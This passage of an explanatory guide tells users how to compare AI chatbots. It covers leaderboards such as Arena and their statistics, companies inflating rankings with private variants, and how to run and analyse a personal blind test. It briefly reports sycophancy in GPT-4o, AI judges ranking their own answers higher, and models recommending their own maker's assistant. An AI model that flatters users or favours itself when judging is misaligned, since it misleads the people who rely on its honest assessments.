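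- All three models had a system prompt that told them to "be warm". If GPT-4o was warm without being asked and GPT-5 was not, this instruction could have hidden the difference.

The last of these may be the most serious. Keeman and Keeman describe their short prompt as a way to see the models' default behaviour, but the dispute was about warmth. They also scored empathy as recognising and acknowledging how somebody feels. A model can do that in an impersonal tone, so a user can call it cold without contradicting the score.

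### What the protesters got right

The protesters were right that GPT-5 had a different manner. OpenAI had intended the change, and evaluators noticed it even when they couldn't see the models' names. VentureBeat reports that the company cut sycophantic answers from 14.5% to under 6% and made GPT-5 less effusive, with fewer emojis, then promised after the complaints to make it "warmer and friendlier". For people who used GPT-4o for company or playful writing, the change was a loss of quality, even if GPT-5 was better at mathematics.

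People who missed GPT-4o had less reason to say that GPT-5 was worse in general, even at personal conversation, where blinded evaluators preferred GPT-5 nearly as often as GPT-4o. Some of what they missed may also have been agreement. If GPT-4o more often told people they were right, they would probably have rated it more highly, perhaps without noticing why. But nobody has measured how much of their preference came from sycophancy and how much from warmth they could have had without it.

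The comparisons also didn't include the models that followed GPT-5. Because they used strangers or scripts, they don't show whether the people most attached to GPT-4o would recognise it without its name, or still prefer it after several weeks with an equally warm successor. Outsiders would now find this hard to test, because the dated versions of GPT-4o still available to developers are older than the one people mourned.

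## How much weight to give benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A vote-based leaderboard ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. Both use far more comparisons than one person could make, and neither depends on that person's habits or loyalties. But they cover other people's tasks, and the leading models are now so close on the best-known leaderboard that their order is a poor guide to which would suit a particular user.

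### What a benchmark score measures

HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two common benchmarks, consist of short programming problems. Researchers run the model's code on test cases, and the score is the share of problems for which the code passes. Nobody's opinion affects the result, so a friendly or famous model gets no advantage.

The score covers only those problems, in the wording the researchers used. A model that does well on them may still do badly on a large project. The questions may also have been in its training data, in which case the score partly measures memorization. A benchmark of spreadsheet arithmetic would give the grant writer useful evidence about A's budgets, but a programming benchmark would give almost none.

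### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. On 22 November 2026, Arena's main text leaderboard covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

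Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. Suppose model X wins 60 of 100 votes against Y, and Y wins 60 of 100 against Z. Each win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so X should be about 140 points above Z and beat it 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This assumes a single number can describe how good a model is, and that assumption fails if X is excellent at poems and poor at contracts.

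Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. A 25-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)), or 53.6%, so voters would prefer the eighth-placed model nearly half the time. The leader's expected win rate is 51% against the second-placed model and 55% against the fifteenth. A 200-point lead would give an expected win rate of about 76%.

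Ratings can also have very wide margins of error when they are based on few votes. On a small board in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top model had 179 votes and a rating of 1,503, plus or minus 47. Its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

Uneven numbers of votes can also make rankings less accurate. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that tested several rating systems by how well they predicted votes the researchers had held back. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, while Glicko, a system from e-sports, was more consistent. In July 2025 Arena began to give less weight to frequent pairings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) acknowledges that this widened the margins of error and produced more ties.

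### How Arena corrects for length and formatting

Voters may favour an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bullet points. Arena calls its correction for this *style control*. As LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains, it extends the Bradley-Terry model with features of the individual comparison. In simplified form, with a single style feature,

log₁₀(odds that X wins) = *d*/400 + *b* × (difference in style),

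where the difference might be how much longer X's answer is. The computer estimates *b* from the votes at the same time as the ratings.

Suppose X and Y are equally good, but X writes longer answers and wins 55% of the votes. Without the correction, X would score 35 points higher, about the gap between first and fifteenth place in November. If longer answers have a similar advantage throughout the data, the correction attributes those 35 points to length, and X and Y get the same score. A corrected gap therefore predicts how often X would win if both answers had the same style, which may differ from how often it wins in practice.

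Arena uses the same method for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their maker had supplied the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias.

Correcting for length and formatting can also remove real differences in quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more. The correction uses an average over all voters, so it may not suit the grant writer, who works to strict word limits and for whom length is part of quality. It also leaves other influences on votes in place, such as people's tendency to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them.

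### How the order changes with the task

Arena also publishes rankings for particular kinds of prompt. In the rankings that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first for creative writing but not among the top fifteen for software. Meta's Muse Wonder did much better at software than at creative writing.

| Model | All text prompts | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
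| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 (1st) | 1,518 (4th) | 1,549 (1st) |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 (4th) | 1,488 (12th) | 1,545 (3rd) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 (8th) | 1,525 (1st) | Below 15th |

Only ratings in the same column are comparable. Arena has one ranking for business and finance and another for writing and language, and the grant writer would learn more from either than from the overall list.

The rankings also give some support to GPT-4o's campaigners, especially on creative writing, since voters didn't know which model they were judging. The March 2025 version, which campaigners asked for in July 2026, ranked 101st overall in November, ahead of GPT-5's two main entries at 113th and 126th. In creative writing it ranked 92nd, and they ranked 138th and 163rd. But Arena's overview lists these older models without ratings, so the gaps in rating may be small, and voters' standards may have changed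 since most of these votes. GPT-5.1, at its higher reasoning setting, ranked above all three in both lists.

A user should also check that an entry matches what they use, because Arena lists some models at a particular reasoning setting, such as "High" or "Max", and lets the maker choose a system prompt.

### Whether companies can improve their rankings unfairly

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reported that a few companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all the variants are equally good, some will score higher by chance, so the best score will tend to be too high.

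The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the paper, Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. In another simulation it describes, testing 50 identical variants made a negligible difference. A rough calculation falls in between: after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would on average be about 22 points too high. That is nearly the gap between first and eighth place in November, although the error would shrink with more votes.

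Arena still lets companies test several variants privately, but its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), reduce the role of luck. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. If a company tested the model privately, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. New votes correct a lucky score, but the company keeps the advantage of having chosen the variant that Arena's voters like best. The simulation with identical variants can't measure that advantage, because real variants differ.

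Meta's entry for Llama 4 shows how large the advantage may be. Meta had customised this version for human preference, and LMArena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). In votes that LMArena released that July, the customised version came ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026 the public version was 260th, 99 places below Gemini 2.5 Flash. Style control may explain part of the difference, because LMArena calculated the earlier ranking without it. Companies that enter a model before its release must now confirm in writing that they will release the same one.

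Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed voters closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models, which gave the makers of closed models more data. They estimated that even limited extra data from Arena could improve performance by up to 112% on a set of test prompts drawn from the site. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may submit as many variants as Arena has room for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. LMArena also says that over 40% of comparisons include an open model.

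Giving less weight to frequent pairings makes the ratings fairer, but it can't undo what a company has learned from the data. Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, and it sells evaluations to AI developers and others. This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, and it has published its ranking code and some of its votes so that outsiders can check the results.

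*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) criticizes such leaderboards more broadly for measuring how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, rather than how well a model does long and consequential work. Arena has partly addressed this by also ranking models on longer tasks since June 2026, using evidence such as whether people download the files a model produces or have to correct it. The criticism still applies to the main text leaderboard, because votes reflect how good an answer seems, and a voter who doesn't notice an invented statistic may vote for the model that supplied it.

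### Why a model may feel different from its scores

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people test models informally, which many users call "vibe-testing". They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their workflow and style. But 92% said they judged answers by correctness, the most common criterion, so most of them wanted more than a pleasant manner.

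The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. They concluded that people adapt a test to themselves by choosing what to ask and how to judge the answer. A benchmark uses the same questions and scoring for everyone.

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether this could change which model wins. They took 100 problems from each of the two programming benchmarks and invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. An AI model rewrote each problem as each of these users might have put it. The beginner, for example, was a statistics student who wanted clear, well-explained code. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

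If only one model's code passed the tests, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, and the researchers weighted each quality by how much the invented user cared about it. The judges saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, in case they favoured whichever answer came first.

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o on 9% of the original MBPP+ problems but on 94% of the personalised ones. It won on 8% of the control versions, so rewording alone did not cause the change. The advanced developer preferred GPT-5.1 on both the original and the personalised problems.

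Both models' code usually passed the tests, so the flip mostly reflected which correct answer suited a beginner better. GPT-5.1 often gives brief answers unless the prompt asks for more, which probably explains much of the result. If so, a user who finds a new model's answers curt could try telling it what they want before going back to the old one.

No real user took part in the main experiment, and GPT-5.1 had three roles in it. It was a contestant, it rewrote the prompts, and it was one of three judges. It may have written prompts that suited its own answers, or preferred those answers when it judged them. Itzhak and colleagues made several checks:

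- When they left out GPT-5.1's votes, its win rate over GPT-4o for the beginner still rose from 14% to 93%. This makes favouritism by the judge an unlikely explanation, but GPT-5.1 had still written the prompts.
- In a different match, against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, they had another model rewrite the prompts and did not use GPT-5.1 as a judge. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 40%, so the preference moved towards it without flipping. GPT-OSS-20B was itself one of the two judges, which may have held the figure down.
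- Six graduate students judged a sample of answers without seeing the models' names. They agreed with the AI judges about 90% of the time on the original problems but only 50% on the personalised ones. They agreed with one another even less on the personalised ones.

The last check is the most troubling, because the flips depend on the personalised problems. It included only eight of them, and the students found the long answers exhausting to compare, so it doesn't show that the AI judges were wrong. But nobody has confirmed that real beginners would change their preference as the judges did. The study gives good evidence that the choice of prompts and criteria can decide which model wins, much weaker evidence about how often that happens to real users, and none about grant applications, since all the tasks were programming problems. The grant writer can check whether it happens in her own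 work by running a blind test with her own prompts and criteria.

### Whether a newer model is better at everything

A new model may be worse than its predecessor at some tasks, even though companies usually present it as an improvement. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of trustworthiness, covering truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and whether the model refuses requests appropriately. Comparing each model with its predecessor on each benchmark gave 40 comparisons, and the newer model scored lower in 19 of them.

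The changes can be uneven. Over three generations, Gemma's truthfulness score fell from 44.8% to 35.2% and then 29.7%, while its score on one of the bias benchmarks went from 31.7% to 30.3% and then 65%. Across all 40 transitions, scores moved up or down by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 in a simulation where only chance changed them.

If scores rose and fell at random, about half the transitions would be regressions, so the 47.5% mainly shows that scores did not improve consistently on these benchmarks. Some of the falls were tiny, such as Gemma's drop from 77.8% to 77.0% on the refusal benchmark. Others may be partly due to the method. Fan and colleagues cut every answer off at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, even when the prompt asked the model to reason first, which could lower the scores of models that had learned to give longer explanations.

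They also used non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks, tested only small models, and treated the count of regressions as exploratory, so the audit can't show how often the newest ChatGPT or Claude models get worse. But it undermines the assumption that a later version must be at least as good at everything, so users have a reason to check which version a published score belongs to. If the score belongs to A's predecessor, the grant writer shouldn't assume A would match it.

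### When public evidence should outweigh experience

Public evidence deserves more weight than the grant writer's own experience when the gap between the models is large and the tasks tested are like hers. It deserves still more when the work involves errors she can't detect, because she can learn little from experience about which model makes fewer of them.

There is no exact cutoff for a large gap between two models' scores. On Arena, a lead of less than about 70 points means that voters would choose the lower-rated model at least 40% of the time, so a user could reasonably trust her own careful comparison over the ranking. At 200 points, they would choose it about a quarter of the time, and she would need strong evidence that her work was an exception. On a benchmark of 200 questions where two models each get about half right, a difference of up to ten percentage points could be due to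 chance.

If the benchmark's tasks are unlike hers, even a large gap in scores may not matter. A model that is far better at programming may be no better at describing a youth club to a funder.

She can add up a budget herself, so a count of the errors in her own drafts is better evidence about budgets than a general score. For errors she can't detect, she needs a benchmark with known answers or expert checking, because Arena's voters may miss the same errors. Suppose she asks both models whether a charity may spend a restricted grant on salaries. She isn't a lawyer, so a wrong answer may look as convincing to her as a right one. If B did much better than A on charity law questions marked by lawyers, she should use B for such questions, even if A has never seemed wrong to her.

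## How to set up a personal blind test

In a blind test, a person compares answers without knowing which model produced each one. This removes the expectation effect, because a famous name can't influence someone who doesn't see it. The person can use prompts from their own work.

The grant writer's test has 40 prompts, and she can check the answers to 20 of them. She compares A's and B's answers to all 40 to find out which model she prefers. She then marks both models' answers to the 20 checkable prompts right or wrong to find out which model is more accurate.

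### The claim and the prompts

She first writes down what she expects and what would change her mind, and sends the note to a colleague. She expects to prefer A's answers and to find fewer mistakes in them. If she prefers A in fewer than 60% of the pairs where she has a preference, she will stop saying that A writes better. She will use B for budgets and factual questions if it gets at least four more of the checkable answers right than A does, since a lead of one or two could easily be luck.

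Without the note, she could interpret any result in A's favor. If A lost, she might decide the prompts were unfair, and if it barely won, she might feel the test proved her right.

Next she chooses the prompts. If she chose them from memory, she would probably favor the jobs that A had done well. So she lists everything she asked an AI model to do in the past year, separates the requests with checkable answers from the rest, and uses a random number generator to draw 20 from each group.

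| Kind of prompt | Number | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets to draw up or correct | 8 | Preference, then right or wrong |
| Questions that a funder's written rules answer | 6 | Preference, then right or wrong |
| Summaries of figures within a word limit | 6 | Preference, then right or wrong |
| Sections of applications | 12 | Preference only |
| Letters and emails to funders | 8 | Preference only |

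Old prompts need some editing. She wrote most of them for A, so she deletes instructions meant only to work around A's habits and keeps those that describe what she wants. She replaces any request to improve a draft that A wrote, since A might continue its own style more easily. She also replaces requests whose original answers she remembers, and removes the names of the people her charities help.

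### The criteria

For every pair, she will ask which answer would need less work before she could send it. She has to choose this question before she reads any answers. Otherwise she might value warmth when A's answer is warmer and brevity when it is shorter.

She also writes a one-line reason for each choice. In *blind testing your chatbot arena style*, the web agency Liip says it found such comments very valuable in its own blind tests because they often reveal problems that automatic scoring misses. More detail would wear her out. Surge AI's evaluators, who applied 13 labels to each model and explained them, spent 750 hours on 850 conversations.

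She writes an answer key for the checkable prompts in advance. She works out the budgets in a spreadsheet and takes the other answers from the funders' rules and the original reports. A model's answer counts as right only if all its figures are correct and it stays within any word limit.

She also has to decide whether to allow ties. Allowing them could let her avoid hard choices, but without them some of her verdicts will be little better than guesses. As a compromise, Surge AI let unsure evaluators say which answer they leaned towards. The grant writer does the same, but counts these pairs as ties when she calculates her preference rate.

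### Collecting the answers

Both models should work under the same conditions. She gives them the same short system prompt about her charities and house style, chooses comparable reasoning settings, and lets both search the web or neither. She leaves out the custom instructions she has refined for A over the past year, because they would give it an advantage. Settings can matter as much as the model. UNU's *gpt 5 and the high school math problem* describes an assistant that got a problem wrong in one mode and right in another, where it ran code to do the calculation.

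She starts a new chat for each prompt and turns memory off. Otherwise A's answer could mention a project that came up only in her earlier chats with A, which would give A an advantage and reveal which answer was A's. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had a similar problem when they asked models to identify who wrote a text. In an early run, a coding tool quoted the account owner's email address, so they sent nearly all their queries through an API instead.

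All the answers should come from the same day or two, in case a company changes a model during the test. The grant writer records the date and the exact model names. She uses each model's first answer unless a technical fault cuts it off, so that both models get one attempt.

A model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so it may seem safer to collect several answers to each. But reading takes time, and more prompts are usually a better use of it. Suppose she uses *n* prompts and compares *k* pairs of answers for each. The variance of her average result is roughly

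*P*/*n* + *R*/(*n* × *k*),

where *P* measures how much the result varies from prompt to prompt and *R* how much it varies when the models answer the same prompt again. If she has time for 40 comparisons, *n* × *k* is 40 and the second term is fixed. The first term is smallest when she uses 40 different prompts. Several answers per prompt make sense if she cares about how reliably a model does one particular job.

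Single replies are also easier to compare than conversations, because once two answers differ, a natural follow-up to one may make no sense after the other. She could send both models the same second message, such as "Cut this by a third", but in a longer conversation she would have to send them different messages.

This limitation matters because a model that starts well may not continue well. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models played a doctor talking to a simulated patient, then ranked the conversations. Qwen 3.5 122B came first after two messages and last after eight.

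### Hiding the names

The grant writer can't collect the answers herself without seeing which model wrote which, so a colleague does it. The colleague shuffles 20 red and 20 black playing cards and turns one over for each prompt, putting A's answer on the left if the card is red and on the right if it is black. A is on the left exactly half the time, so any preference the grant writer has for one side won't favour either model. The colleague keeps the record of which answer is whose and stays away while she judges, to avoid giving anything away through facial expressions.

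The letter assigned to each model has to change from pair to pair. In a newsletter's blind test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, many readers assumed that each letter always stood for the same model. *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (aiblewmymind, 2026) admits that this may have biased the votes, since anyone who believes that A is always Claude votes on A differently.

Someone working alone could use a short script instead. It would send each prompt to both models through their APIs, randomize which answer appears on which side, and save the key in a separate file. A person who can't write the script could ask an AI model to write it, then try it on a few invented prompts before the real test.

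Ready-made tools hide names too, though most suit practice better than this test:

- **Arena.** According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, the site chooses both hidden models itself, so she couldn't ask for A and B. Its Side by Side mode lets her choose the models but shows their names. Arena may also publish conversations in research datasets, so it is no place for a confidential draft.
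- **compar:IA.** The French government's free site, compar:IA, lets people talk to two hidden models for as long as they like before they choose. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, explain that it needs no account and publishes the conversations, except for about 5% in which a filter detects personal data. In SKEMA's *Which AI is the most expert?*, a tester admired an answer that felt like the work of a major company's app. It came from a small Google model, and the other answer came from a model thirty times as large.
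- **Open WebUI.** This program runs on the user's own system. Open WebUI's *Evaluation* describes an "arena model" that picks at random from a list for each message, and the list could consist of A and B alone. The feature is off by default, and a request for a second answer may go to the same model again.
- **VibeUI.** This desktop program comes closest to what she needs. Its documentation, by TuringWorks, says that the user picks both models, the program assigns the sides by coin flip, and the names stay hidden until the user votes.

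Arena, compar:IA and VibeUI all show the models' names after every vote. Over 40 pairs, the grant writer would learn to recognise each model's style, and her later judgements would no longer be blind. With her colleague's help, she sees no names until the end.

### Judging, guessing and revealing

Judging is tiring. Of the 134 readers who voted in the first round of the newsletter's test, only 111 were still voting by the eighth. The grant writer makes 50 judgements, because she sees ten of the pairs twice. At six minutes each, they take five hours, so she spreads them over five sessions.

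In each session she reads ten pairs, makes her choices and writes her reasons. She doesn't consult the answer key yet, because her choices on the checkable prompts should show which answers *seem* better to her. Later she can use the key to see how often she preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

After the last session, she goes through the 40 pairs again and guesses which answer in each came from model A. She leaves this until the end because guessing earlier would keep the models' names in her mind. Then she marks the checkable answers against the key, with the names still hidden. Her colleague reveals which model wrote each answer only after she finishes marking.

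### When style gives the model away

Removing the models' names may not make the test blind, because models have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues gave AI models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked who had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The clues in the explanations included GPT's hedged claims, Claude's dry wit and the spaces around its dashes, and Gemini's clichés and mixture of straight and curly quotation marks.

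The same models were poor at naming the exact version, and Opus 5.5 never did so for text from the 24 models released in 2026. A blind test should therefore work better between two versions from one company, such as GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, than between models from rival companies. These studies did not include anyone who had used one model every day for a year, so it is unclear how well the grant writer would recognise A.

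If she can't tell the models apart, she should guess right about 20 times in 40, and luck alone would give her 26 or more only about 4% of the time. She has to guess every time, even when she has no idea. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a small surgical trial in which some patients said they didn't know which treatment they had received. When the researchers counted these patients' forced guesses instead, the estimate of how many patients had seen through the blinding rose in one group and fell in the other.

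A high score still doesn't prove that she recognised A's style. She may have guessed that A wrote whichever answer she preferred. If she preferred A's answer in 70% of the pairs, this habit alone would make 70% of her guesses correct.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, a trial of laser treatment for nerve pain, 25 of the 33 patients who had the real treatment correctly guessed after three weeks that they had. Patients mostly explained their guesses by whether they felt better, and none gave a reason that suggested the blinding had failed.

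The grant writer can separate the two explanations by looking at the pairs in which she preferred B's answer. If she recognises A's style, most of her guesses on those pairs should be right too. If she was only assuming that the answer she liked better came from A, most of them will be wrong.

Even if she really can recognise A's answers, her judgements weren't necessarily biased. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated answers from therapists and from AI models, and their ability to tell the two apart did not significantly predict their ratings. But unlike her, those people had no favourite to defend. If she recognises A often, she could ask a colleague who has used neither model to judge some of the pairs. Her marks on the checkable prompts are much less likely to be biased, because a sum is right or wrong whoever wrote it.

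### Whether to remove the formatting

She could make A harder to recognise by removing headings, bullet points and bold type from every answer, much as the creator of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 voting site did. But a clear layout may be one of A's real strengths, and the test would no longer measure it.

Removing the formatting also hides a model's identity less than one might expect. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (*Every Model Leaves a Trace*, 2026) trained a program to identify which of eight models wrote an answer, then removed more and more of the clues.

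| What the program saw | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 81% |
| Opening and closing words and formatting removed | 72% |
| Capitals, punctuation and emojis removed as well | 67% |
| Answers fully paraphrased, with capitals, punctuation and formatting removed | 56% |
| Guessing at random | 12.5% |

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a program to identify which of four models had written a text. When they asked the models to write in plain text, the program's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Much of what identifies a model is its choice of words, which a tester can't remove without replacing the writing they want to judge.

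The best rule is to remove whatever the final reader will never see. If a funder's online form accepts only plain text, the grant writer loses nothing if her colleague deletes the headings. The colleague can also cut greetings and offers of further help, and make the dashes and quotation marks uniform. These changes would be wrong for someone testing which model is better company, because the greetings and emojis may be part of what they enjoy.

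### Repeating some pairs

Her own verdicts may be unreliable too. To measure this, her colleague picks ten pairs from the first two sessions and slips them into the last three with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, used the same check on a tenth of its comparisons. On average, its human judges gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

She gets two measures from the repeated pairs. *Consistency* is the share of these pairs on which she makes the same choice both times. Someone who always chose the answer on the left would score zero, because the repeat swaps the sides. Someone who chose at random, without ties, would average 50%.

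*Side bias* shows up in the repeated pairs where she chose a different answer the second time. If she chose the left-hand answer both times in nearly all of these pairs, its position probably influenced her. Ten repeats may produce only two or three such pairs, so she should also check how often she chose the left across all 40 original pairs. She leaves the repeats out of her preference rate because including them would count those ten prompts twice.

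Some inconsistency is harmless. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that AI judges changed their verdicts mostly when the two answers were close in quality. One small model could hardly decide between close answers, yet it ranked the texts about as well as much more consistent judges because its verdicts on the clear cases were enough. The grant writer should worry more if she reverses a choice she had called easy.

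### Why not to use an AI judge

AI models tend to favour their own answers even when they can't see the names, which is a reason not to have one judge the 40 pairs, even though it would be quicker. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. The researchers measured the bias for each answer by taking the average place the other seven models gave it and subtracting the place given by the model that wrote it. If the others put an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it put it second, the bias is two places.

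All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the least, at 0.32. Because the calculation compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, a model doesn't look biased just because it writes well. The researchers had not yet compared the rankings with doctors' opinions, so a judge that disagreed with the rest may sometimes have been right, but it is unlikely that all eight were right to rank their own answers higher.

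The bias was about as large when the judges had no scoring criteria, and showing them the names reduced it by only 0.09 places. In the blog-post study mentioned earlier, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, false names changed the votes by up to 50 percentage points, but the study used only 30 posts and older models. Even without names, each of the three models chose its own post as the best at least 45% of the time, which differences in quality alone can't explain.

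An AI judge from a third company would not be grading its own answer in the grant writer's test, but it could have other biases. The AI judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) agreed with people only about 70% of the time and tended to favour whichever answer came second. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and a preference for length would be a poor guide for someone who writes to a word limit. More basically, no AI judge can determine which draft she would rather work with.

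Asking a model which assistant is best is even less useful. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports the answers many models gave to that question. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models recommended it in 15%.

### What a blind test leaves out

The grant writer turned memory off to make the test fair, but in daily use A's assistant may save her time because its memory already contains details about her charities. She also reads saved answers, so she won't see how quickly each model replies, but she can time that separately. To find out how well the models help with a month-long application, she would have to keep a log while working with both.

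The test also can't measure what her bond with A is worth. She may fail to recognise A's answers, but she could also fail to recognise a friend's typed letter and still care about the friend just as much.

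## How to read the results of a blind test

In her blind test, the grant writer preferred A's answer to 23 of the 40 prompts and B's to 13, and the other 4 were ties. On the 20 prompts with checkable answers, B was right 17 times and A 14 times. She seems to like A more even though B seems to be right more often. But luck could produce either lead, and she can find out how easily by comparing her results with coin tosses.

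### The sign test

If someone likes two models equally and can't tell which one wrote which answer, their choices should look like tosses of a fair coin. The sign test gives the chance that a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided as theirs. It leaves out ties, because a tie favours neither model.

The chance of exactly *k* heads in *n* tosses is

C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* tosses. Twenty tosses can come out in 1,048,576 ways, and 60,460 of these contain 14 or more heads. That is 5.8%. A tester would have been just as impressed if the other model had won 14 times, so we double the figure and get 0.12. This is the two-sided p-value.

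| Wins in 20 decided comparisons | Two-sided p-value | Probability that the true preference rate is above one half (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 81% |
| 13 | 0.26 | 91% |
| 14 | 0.12 | 96% |
| 15 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 99.6% |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that rule, 15 wins are significant and 14 aren't, although they differ by only one answer. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) advises against basing a decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

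### What a p-value means

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the tester likes the models equally, so a p-value of 0.12 does not mean there is a 12% chance that this is true. Misreading it this way is very common, even among experts. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistics. One study asked two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or shows how probable it is. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both correctly.

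A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. If people preferred one model in 5,200 of 10,000 comparisons, the p-value would be below 0.0001, but they would have preferred the other model 48% of the time.

A small p-value also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation relies on all the researcher's assumptions, including those about how they collected the data and chose what to report. If the grant writer had recognised A's style and favoured it out of loyalty, she could have got a tiny p-value even if A's answers were no better.

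### The Bayesian reading

Most people want to know how likely it is that they really prefer one model. They can calculate this with Bayesian statistics, but only if they first specify a *prior*, which is what they believed before the test. Their true preference rate is how often they would choose that model over an endless supply of similar prompts. A uniform prior treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

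After *w* wins and *l* losses, the plausibility of each possible rate *r* is proportional to

*r*ʷ × (1 − *r*)ˡ.

With 14 wins and 6 losses, about 96% of the area under this curve lies above one half, so given a uniform prior, there is about a 96% probability that the tester prefers the winning model. This looks like much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.12, but both numbers come from the same 20 choices. The 96% covers only one direction, and it includes even a slight preference, such as a true rate of 51%.

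A uniform prior is also rather generous, because it treats a true rate of 95% as just as likely as one of 50%, even though voters on Arena are nearly evenly divided between the leading models. A more sceptical tester might start as if they had already seen each model win nine times. This lowers the probability from 96% to about 90%, and the best estimate of the true rate from 68% to 60%.

### How many comparisons a test needs

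A test's *power* is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a real difference of a certain size. Researchers often aim for 80%. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of decided comparisons for 80% power at the 5% level:

*N* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²,

where *p* is the true preference rate. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a true rate of 70%, the top line is 0.98 + 0.385, or 1.365. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 46.6, which we round up to 47.

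| True preference rate | Comparisons needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 36 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 16% |
| 70% | 47 | 61% |
| 80% | 20 | 96% |

The formula is an approximation, and NIST's correction would raise the 194 to 204. Either way, a personal test can detect a strong preference but will usually miss a mild one.

A small test can also exaggerate a preference. With 36 decided comparisons, the grant writer needed at least 25 wins for one model, or 69%, to get a significant result. If she actually preferred that model 60% of the time, a significant result in its favor would overestimate her preference.

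### Whether she really prefers A

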